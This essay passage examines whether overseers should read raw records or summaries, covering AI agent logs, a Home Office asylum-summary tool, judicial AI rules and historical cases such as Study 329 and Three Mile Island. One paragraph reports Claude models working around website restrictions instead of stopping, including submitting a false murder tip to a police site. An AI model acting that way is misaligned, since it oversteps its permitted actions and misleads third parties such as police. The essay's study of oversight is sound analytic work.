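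The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also showed them a quicker check for a different task. The agent had to work out when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when in the air. Ryo looks at a graph with one line for the left front leg and one for the right. The legs alternate as the fly walks, so the lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they move together, something has already gone wrong.

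The graph is a summary that leaves out nearly everything in the data. It works because Ryo knows what it should look like and why, so he can judge the result without relying on the agent. This is quite different from a report in which the agent chooses what to mention.

Checking that the lines alternate still misses some errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of the video. The lines would still alternate, but each label would describe the wrong moment. Catching that would take a separate check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

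Reading all the steps isn't always worth it. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Someone who only wanted to know whether the answer was right could probably look it up faster. The steps matter more when nobody can check the answer directly, or when a right answer reached by the wrong method is no use, as in the fly experiment.

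Passi and Singh conclude that developers should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, by showing users the few signs that would reveal a failure while they can still act on it. Ryo's graph is a good example, but it took a specialist to know which sign to show. Their report offers examples from fieldwork rather than failure rates, and it isn't fully independent of the position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, since Passi helped write both. The laboratory team was also looking for failures, because its job was to test agents. A biologist who only wanted the result would have had less reason to investigate a number that seemed right.

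### Records inside AI companies

AI companies hold their models' work records and employ people who can understand them, but they may still be slow to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

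A false murder tip is easy to understand, and Anthropic presumably had the log of the run all along and the authority to act on it, so the delay most likely happened because nobody read the relevant part. A scanner that flagged every form an agent submitted to an outside website might have found the tip the same day, but someone would have had to think of looking for such submissions. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone reading the logs.

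Outsiders rarely get to see such records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so access gave the public a different account from the one the company had provided.

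Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's summary. Although METR is more independent than Anthropic, readers still can't check its main conclusion against the evidence behind it.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Government officials also use AI summaries to make decisions about people, often with less technical knowledge than evaluators have. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a tool that summarises the transcripts of claimants' interviews. Most of what the public knows about the tool's performance comes from Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. The group's report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), draws on ministers' answers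 and letters and on replies to freedom-of-information requests. The group says the tool is built on GPT-4o, now an old model, and that all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026.

The Home Office first tested the tool in a pilot. Norris (2026) reported in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them.

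In ordinary use, nobody reviews every AI summary of a Home Office asylum interview before it is used. Open Rights Group found that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. According to a freedom-of-information reply cited in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained.

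If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged a second time, and 30 failed that review. If all 56 came from the original 203, the confirmed failure rate is about 15%. The comparison with the pilot's 9% is also rough, because the two checks used different standards.

The new standard is more lenient about omissions. Specialists score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't make it fail. It fails if they consider it useless for getting an overview of the case, or if it scores badly for consistency. The claimant is the person best placed to notice an omission, but Open Rights Group found that claimants are not told when AI has summarised their case. They can correct the record of their interview, according to Illingworth, but they can't see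 the summary.

The sample of 203 summaries was easily large enough to show that failures are common, but it did almost nothing to protect individual claimants, because about 997 of every 1,000 summaries went unchecked. That share is an estimate, since the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced. Illingworth reaches a similar figure by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the department handles in a month.

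On that assumption, a failure rate of 15% would mean about 10,500 poor summaries in four months. Over the same period, caseworkers sent seven reports to the tool's complaints inbox. Some caseworkers may have noticed problems without reporting them, especially if a summary was unhelpful rather than wrong. But the gap is too wide for managers to treat few complaints as evidence that the summaries are good.

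### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office defends its AI asylum tools by saying that people make the decisions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that caseworkers can't use them in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Ministers also say that caseworkers still read every document, and the department checks each month whether they have read all the evidence. If so, caseworkers read the raw record, which most overseers of AI agents don't do.

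Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against its source. Reading a transcript and checking a summary are different tasks. A caseworker who has read in the summary that a claimant left home in March may miss a line in the transcript that says May, much as people in the stop-sign experiment accepted a wrong detail about something they had seen.

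The pilot also suggests that caseworkers read the transcript differently when they have a summary. They reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That may be too strong, because someone who knows the outline of a story can follow the details more quickly. But the pilot didn't test whether caseworkers still noticed as much in the shorter time. The designers also left out references from the summaries to the matching transcript passages, to keep the tool simple.

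The 23-minute saving was also measured under better conditions than caseworkers now have, because specialists had already removed the worst 9% of summaries. A caseworker who carefully compared every live summary with its transcript might lose much of the time saved.

The independent inspector of borders and immigration may investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. An inspector with access to both transcripts and summaries could test whether the summaries change caseworkers' decisions, which the current check doesn't measure. Some caseworkers would decide from the transcript alone and others from the transcript and summary, and the inspector would compare their decisions on the same cases.

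### Rules for judges

Judges have always relied on other people, particularly law clerks, to condense material for them. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued guidelines that treat AI similarly. According to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026), individual judges will not usually have to disclose using an AI tool, any more than they would for using a clerk or translation software. Courts, however, must be open about which tools they use and should be ready to explain how they evaluated the tools and who oversees them. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

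An AI tool that summarizes case files is only partly comparable to a clerk. A judge can ask a clerk why a fact is missing and will learn over time whose work needs checking. A judge could do some of this with an AI tool, but only by comparing its summaries with the files. The two sides in a case can limit the harm from an omission even if they don't know about the summary, because each has a reason to raise any important fact that helps it. An asylum claimant interviewed by an official has less opportunity to do this before the decision.

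CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines on generative AI in 2026. The guidelines allow it for some supporting tasks, but not as a replacement for judicial reasoning, deliberation or the assessment of evidence. It's unclear how they apply to summaries, because a judge who reads an AI summary of a witness's testimony still assesses the evidence, but only the part that the tool included.

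One Canadian court has a more practical rule for its clerks. It told a Canadian Lawyer survey that they may use AI-generated summaries of earlier cases to navigate a case but may not cite the summaries directly. A clerk who wants to rely on an earlier case has to cite the judgment itself, which gives them a reason to open it. British caseworkers also use their tool to navigate, according to the Home Office, but they don't have to trace what they rely on back to the transcript. The clerks' rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to check, though it only covers what ends up in the clerk's work.

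## Cases in which overseers obtained the underlying records

Long before modern AI, doctors, political leaders and power-station operators had to rely on other people's summaries. Sometimes they, or others on their behalf, obtained the underlying records. Enough documents survive from the cases below to show what those people read, how long it took them and whether it changed anything.

### Flu drugs and 160,000 pages

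In 2009, governments were stockpiling the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. That belief was based in large part on a 2003 paper by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials run by the drug's maker, Roche, and reported 59% fewer hospital admissions among people with influenza. Cochrane, a network of researchers who assess medical evidence, had relied on the paper in a review. Then Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never been published in full in a journal. The Cochrane reviewers had therefore accepted a summary of data they hadn't seen.

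The reviewers asked for the clinical study reports, long documents that companies write for drug regulators, which give each trial's plan, methods and detailed results. Roche agreed in 2009 to share its data, but the full set arrived only after four years of argument, according to Science-Based Medicine's *New evidence, same conclusion*. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the resulting review, had 12 authors and drew on more than 160,000 pages about 46 trials of oseltamivir and a similar drug, zanamivir.

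They found that oseltamivir relieved adults' symptoms about 17 hours sooner, in an illness that lasts about a week, and caused nausea in one extra person for every 28 treated. They found no reduction in hospital admissions.

Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. The main disagreement is about which patients to count. Jefferson and colleagues counted everyone who entered a trial with flu-like symptoms, since doctors usually prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has influenza. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues published a Roche-funded analysis of individual patients' data in *The Lancet*. Among patients whose tests confirmed influenza, they found that 0.6% of those on the drug went into hospital, against 1.7% of those on placebo. Jefferson's team had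 argued that the drug may affect the test, which would make the confirmed groups hard to compare. Both teams had far more than a published summary, but they still disagreed because they had asked different questions about much the same trials.

The effect on policy was mixed. In 2017, the World Health Organization moved oseltamivir (Tamiflu) from the core to the complementary section of its list of essential medicines. According to Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drugs. Science-Based Medicine argued that the full data supported the earlier conclusion that the drug is modestly useful. That is fair for ordinary flu symptoms, but governments had bought their stockpiles mainly to prevent serious illness, and Britain alone had spent £424 million on Tamiflu.

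### Study 329

In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues published the results of Study 329, a trial in which 275 adolescents with depression took the antidepressant paroxetine, an older drug or a placebo. They described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015, *The BMJ*). Paroxetine's maker, now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), funded the trial.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the protocol (the plan the company had written before the trial began), the company's clinical study report, and about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had noted what happened to each patient.

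They needed only the protocol and the company's report to judge whether the drug worked. On the protocol's main measure, a depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and the protocol had treated 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. These figures matched the company's report. Keller and colleagues had reported a benefit by using four extra measures that were not in the protocol.

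Relabelling the adverse events made a large difference to the safety results. The company's coding system had classed most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". Keller and colleagues reported such events in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 and two, partly because they included the weeks in which patients came off the drug. Keller and colleagues had also put psychiatric problems in the same category as headaches and dizziness, which are common on any treatment. That category contained 115 events among the 93 patients on paroxetine and 65 among the 87 on placebo, so the rate was about 1.7 times as high on paroxetine. Without the headaches and dizziness, the totals are 61 and 15, and the rate is 3.8 times as high.

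The case report forms took the most work. GSK provided them only through a remote desktop that displayed one page at a time and did not allow printing or annotation. In practice, only one person could do the reading, a research psychologist trained in the standard dictionary for coding side effects, and a clinician checked her decisions. They spent about a thousand hours on 93 of the 275 forms, choosing patients who had left the trial early or become suicidal. If the forms were similar in length, they covered about 26 pages an hour and would have needed nearly 3,000 hours for the whole set. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they opened. One form contained a sheet that listed pages 114 to 223 as missing and gave no reason.

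In those thousand hours, Le Noury and colleagues found 50 side effects that the company had not copied into its listing of 443 for the same patients. They conclude that nobody can analyse harms properly without the forms. Their evidence partly supports this, since a listing that omits about a tenth of the events is a poor basis for judging safety. But they could count the suicidal events and correct the misleading categories from the company's report, which was shorter and already on its website. Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, credit the forms with more of the recoding than the published tables support.

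The seven authors also included psychiatrists and a specialist from an institute for evidence-based health care, and they sent each other more than 250,000 words of email over two years. Kennedy's more recent review was narrower and took less time. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), Kennedy reported spending over 200 hours on regulators' documents, trial documents and legal filings about a single antidepressant trial.

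Le Noury and colleagues disclosed two competing interests in their reanalysis of Study 329. One of them had testified as an expert for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents about the trial. They coded side effects without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and they published their data so that others could check it. They also acknowledge that three of the patients they counted as suicidal or self-injuring could reasonably be classified differently. GSK maintained that the 2001 paper reflected its authors' honest views, and nine of those authors rejected the reanalysis. According to the company's report, the extra measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before the results were unblinded. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for that plan but never received it.

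By 2015, doctors already had good reason to be careful about prescribing paroxetine to young people. *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, in Psychiatric News, described the reanalysis as unlikely to change prescribing because US regulators had first warned about the drug's risks for young people more than a decade earlier. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents.

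The journal that published the 2001 paper took no visible action until 2025, when it attached an expression of concern shortly after a lawyer sued for a retraction. Doshi called the notice "devoid of detail", according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal had still not finished its own review the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The paper stayed in print because the people who had read the underlying records had no authority over it.

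### Churchill and the decrypts

In August 1940, Winston Churchill told his staff that he wanted the original intelligence documents, not reports that had been "sifted and digested". In the same note, he asked an aide, Desmond Morton, to look at everything and pass on what was important, so he was replacing summarisers he distrusted with an aide he trusted.

The most valuable documents were German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, which codebreakers at Bletchley Park read and translated. Nobody could have read them all while running a government. According to Ghost Bombers' *Files AIR 40/2687 and /2697*, Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, chose the handful of messages in each file that reached Churchill. These messages appear to be identical to those in the main archive, so Menzies controlled which messages Churchill read but apparently did not alter them.

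Churchill's memoirs contain the best argument for giving overseers the underlying records. At the end of March 1941, he read that Germany had ordered armoured divisions from the Balkans to Poland, then halted the move after a coup in Yugoslavia. He concluded that Hitler meant to invade the Soviet Union, which many in British intelligence still doubted. He warned Stalin, who ignored him. This is Churchill's own account, written after the war, when everyone knew he had been right.

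Churchill's official biographer, Martin Gilbert, takes a favourable view of his use of the decrypts. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes how they revealed German weaknesses in the North African desert, including fuel shortages. But one of its examples can also support the opposite view. On 4 May 1941, Churchill drew General Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, to a decrypt in which a German general who had been inspecting Rommel's forces reported that they were exhausted and short of supplies. Churchill pressed for an attack. The British attacked in May and June but failed both times, and Churchill replaced Wavell.

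The German report was genuine, and its author had no idea that the British would read it. But he was writing to superiors who controlled supplies and wanted Rommel to stop advancing, so he had reason to emphasize shortages. Analysts who had read months of such messages would have been better able to allow for that. The June attack also failed because of unreliable tanks and strong German anti-tank guns, so the decrypt was only part of the cause.

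Greece is another disputed case. According to Gilbert's *Churchill and Intelligence* (2010), the British cabinet would not have agreed unanimously to aid Greece in 1941 without the Enigma decrypts. The expedition ended in evacuation within weeks and left the desert army weaker. Ministers may have had sound political reasons for keeping a promise to an ally. If so, they were well informed about the German attack through the decrypts but still couldn't stop it.

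Churchill may have done more to put raw data to use by paying for other people to read it than by reading it himself. In October 1941, codebreakers wrote to him that intercepted messages from the Middle East had been going undecoded since May for lack of about twenty trained typists. The National Archives' *Record revealed* reproduces the letter and Churchill's handwritten note of 22 October, which ordered his chief military assistant to make sure the codebreakers had everything they needed.

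### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who distrusted the CIA's summaries also went back to the underlying intelligence reports. CIA analysts had found contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda but no working partnership. A small team under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reread the individual reports and reached a much more alarming conclusion. Feith's staff presented it to senior officials, including some at the White House, in 2002.

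The presentation by Feith's office listed as a known contact a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers. Intelligence agencies had not been able to confirm the report of that meeting, and the 9/11 Commission later found that the evidence did not support it. In 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Feith's office had given decision-makers intelligence assessments that conflicted with the agencies' consensus, and that this was inappropriate though not illegal. Feith replied that policy officials had been criticising the CIA's work, as they should. That is hard to object to in principle, since the CIA's own conclusions about Iraqi weapons were badly wrong.

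Much of the raw material also came from people who wanted the United States to go to war. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, supplied defectors who told stories about weapons and terrorist training, and it told Congress in 2002 that its reports went directly to officials at the Pentagon and in the vice president's office. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had argued for an invasion, told the journalist Seymour Hersh in 2003 that officials had dismantled the screening process that kept bad information from reaching top policymakers.

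Those filters were not working well either. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2006 that the agencies themselves had used false information from the exile group's sources to support key assessments. A presidential commission found in 2005 that a military intelligence service had circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, without trying to check whether he was truthful. He later admitted inventing his story of mobile germ-weapons laboratories.

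The direct channels' contribution to the war is therefore disputed. Officials who read only the agencies' finished work would still have read that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Those who read the underlying reports might have noticed how little evidence supported that claim. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgments in the agencies' October 2002 estimate either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it.

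Before the Senate voted on the Iraq war in 2002, senators could read the full National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs in a secure room. It ran to about 90 pages, short enough to finish in an afternoon, and included dissents by the State Department's analysts. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

### Three Mile Island

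At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Water drained through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, and part of the reactor core melted.

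The light gave a one-word summary that was wrong, but the operators also had readings that could have corrected it. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe behind the valve, rising radiation, a filling sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. The operators noticed the hot pipe but dismissed it because that valve or another had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe was usually warm. They also saw a gauge reading they took to mean that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The gauge measured the level in one tank, which rises when steam forms elsewhere in the system, but they had been trained to treat it as a measure of the whole system.

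More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. A shift supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even in normal operation. A printer recorded every alarm in order, which was as close to a raw log as a control room of that time could get, but it fell more than two hours behind events. The magazine *Physics Today* quotes the Commission on an error in the first seconds, when an operator missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the backup water supply. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Nobody opened the valves for eight minutes.

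Other investigators blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought this did not explain why competent people had turned the cooling down. It pointed to poor training and a confusing control room. The operators eventually stopped the leak by closing a second valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

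In September 1977, the same type of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors studied the event and, more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, warned his colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

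After the accident, US regulators required plants to improve the raw data by installing an indicator of the valve's actual position, and to add a summary display that shows the few most important measurements in one place.

### Five features compared

The cases differ in five ways that seem likely to affect whether a reader can use a raw record. The table's entries are judgments, and a historian could fairly dispute several of them.

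| Case | Definite question | Expert readers | Ample time | Record its subject could not rewrite | Readers independent of the summary's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir | Yes, though critics preferred another | Yes | Yes | Mostly. Roche wrote the reports, but for regulators and years earlier | Yes |
| Study 329 | Yes, fixed by the protocol | Yes | Yes | Mostly. Doctors filled in the forms, but GSK held them and pages were missing | Yes, though two had worked for its opponents |
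| Churchill's decrypts | Seldom | In strategy more than in intelligence analysis | No | Yes. The Germans did not know he was reading | Largely |
| Iraq reports | Yes, but many readers favoured one answer | Some | Yes | No. Interested sources supplied much of it | Of the CIA, but not of the case for war |
| Three Mile Island | No | Trained, but not for this fault | No | Yes | Yes |

Three Mile Island is the clearest evidence that direct access to data is not enough, even when nobody is trying to mislead the people reading it. The operators read the panel themselves, but they lacked a definite question, the right training and time. The engineer who studied the Davis-Besse accident had all three and reached the right diagnosis from similar readings. He also knew from the start that a valve had stuck open, which the operators at Three Mile Island needed to know.

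In the Iraq case, readers had plenty of time and a clear question, but they reached the wrong conclusion because they trusted reports whose sources wanted to persuade them. Rereading those reports would not have revealed that Curveball was lying. Someone had to question him or compare his story with evidence he hadn't supplied. Log entries written by an AI agent about its own work have the same weakness.

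A definite question saves reading time and also helps others check the work. The protocol for Study 329 stated in advance which results would count. Keller and colleagues still reported other measures, but the protocol allowed later readers to see that they had done so. Feith's team had no such plan to check its work against, and readers who search thousands of reports for links between two enemies will find some, whatever the truth is. An overseer could do the same as the protocol by writing down, before an agent starts work, what would be a reason to refuse approval. The payroll engineer might have written "any record that fails a check" and then searched the log for that.

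Reviewers' independence is hard to judge because the people most willing to spend a thousand hours on someone else's records usually suspect that something is wrong with the records, as Le Noury's team and Feith's team both did. Le Noury and colleagues followed a plan that their opponents had written, hid the drug names while coding and published the data, so outsiders could check their work for bias. Outsiders could not check the Pentagon briefings by Feith's team in this way because they were secret.

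The table does not show whether the people who read the records could act on them. Neither medical team could withdraw a drug or retract a paper, and the engineer who understood the Davis-Besse accident could not instruct operators at another company's plant. Churchill could act on what he read but had little time. Today, the people who read AI agents' logs are often evaluators with time and training. The person who has to approve an agent's next step is more like the operator at the panel.

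### Archives nobody opened

Five cases can't show which feature matters most. The medical teams had nearly all the features and the operators lacked three, so any one of those three, or their combination, could explain the difference. The features also come from cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find features that fit.

A more serious problem is that these cases are famous because their outcomes were dramatic. A team that spends a thousand hours on a trial's records and confirms the published paper may not publish its work, and few people will remember it if it does. Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature in 2014 and found only 37 published reanalyses of trial data, 13 of which reached a different conclusion from the original. That rate of about a third probably overstates how often access would change a conclusion if researchers picked trials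 at random.

In 2016, Navar and colleagues examined three online platforms through which drug companies offered researchers data from more than 3,000 trials. Researchers had requested data from only about one in six. Some of the remaining trials may have problems like those in Study 329, but outside researchers are unlikely to find them unless they request the data.

The historical record may also understate the benefits of raw access. Historians know a great deal about the decrypt that encouraged Churchill to press Wavell to attack, because the attack failed and people argued about it afterwards. They know much less about times when a leader read an original message, dropped a bad idea and told nobody why.
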